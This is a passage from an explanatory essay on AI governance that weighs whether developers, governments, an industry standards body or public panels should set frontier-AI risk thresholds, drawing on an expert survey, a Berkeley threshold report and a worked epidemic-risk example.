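The survey is weak evidence about what the public wants. The researchers chose whom to invite, and they acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also co-wrote Koessler and colleagues' paper arguing for risk thresholds. A separate consultation was open to anyone, but only 45 people took part.

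### Who should decide?

Developers know their models best and can respond fastest when a test gives an alarming result. But they profit from a release, and other people bear most of the risk. Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of safety. They want independent bodies to help set thresholds as well as check whether models stay below them. They think joint industry initiatives are not necessarily independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

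An elected government has a better claim than a developer does to decide how much risk the public should bear, since voters can remove it. But it may not set a strict limit, or any limit. President Trump has dismissed talk of danger to humanity as a "HOAX", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), and Congress has not passed a federal AI law. Governments also depend on developers for much of what they know about the models. Experts told the Associated Press that the companies appear to be using their warnings partly to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic's draft bill fits that description, although any company that wants regulation has to propose some form of it.

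A standards body like the one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up could combine technical knowledge with some independence from any single company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the companies' talks to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which proposed a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the regulator of American stockbrokers. The proposed body would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

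The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers, is a private organisation, but a government agency supervises it. An AI standards body would need a similar supervisor. Without one, it would depend on the companies it tested, and they might all prefer a loose limit. Applying the same limit to every member would still reduce the pressure that a careless rival puts on the others, but the body would not by itself represent the people at risk.

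*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, favours deliberation among many groups. It recommends that they map each harm's likelihood against its severity, compare the risk with a suitable baseline, leave a margin of safety, and add qualitative assessments where numbers are unavailable. It also recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now over setting better ones too late.

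Its history suggests that who takes part affects the result. The first draft, in November 2024, covered only the capabilities that malicious users might exploit. After a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, the writers added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. Most developers' frameworks leave these harms out, and a panel that included people who had lost work or suffered discrimination would be less likely to overlook them.

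Some experts in the survey raised the usual objection to public members, that they lack technical knowledge. Public input averaged 0.66, compared with 1.43 for input from academic and research institutions. The objection is strong when the panel must decide whether a score on a virology test means that a novice could make a weapon. It is much weaker when the panel must decide whether faster medical research justifies a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster. Biologists and programmers have no special authority on that question, though they can estimate the chance and the benefits for the panel.

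The work could therefore be divided. A regulator, advised by a panel with public members, would set the acceptable risk. Developers and outside specialists would work out which capabilities and safeguards keep a model's risk within that limit, and accredited third parties would check the result. The surveyed experts preferred such third parties as verifiers (1.28). They were neutral about a similar arrangement in which governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds, perhaps because it gave no role to anyone else.

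The two kinds of question would still affect each other. Suppose the panel decides that AI may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. With Righetti's central values, a model would reach that limit if it raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus by about 0.3 percentage points. No realistic trial could detect so small a gain, so the specialists would have to tell the panel that nobody could show a model met the limit. The panel could then accept a higher risk, or keep the limit and require safeguards on every model that might exceed it. To choose, it would need to know what the safeguards would cost and how many legitimate users they would obstruct.
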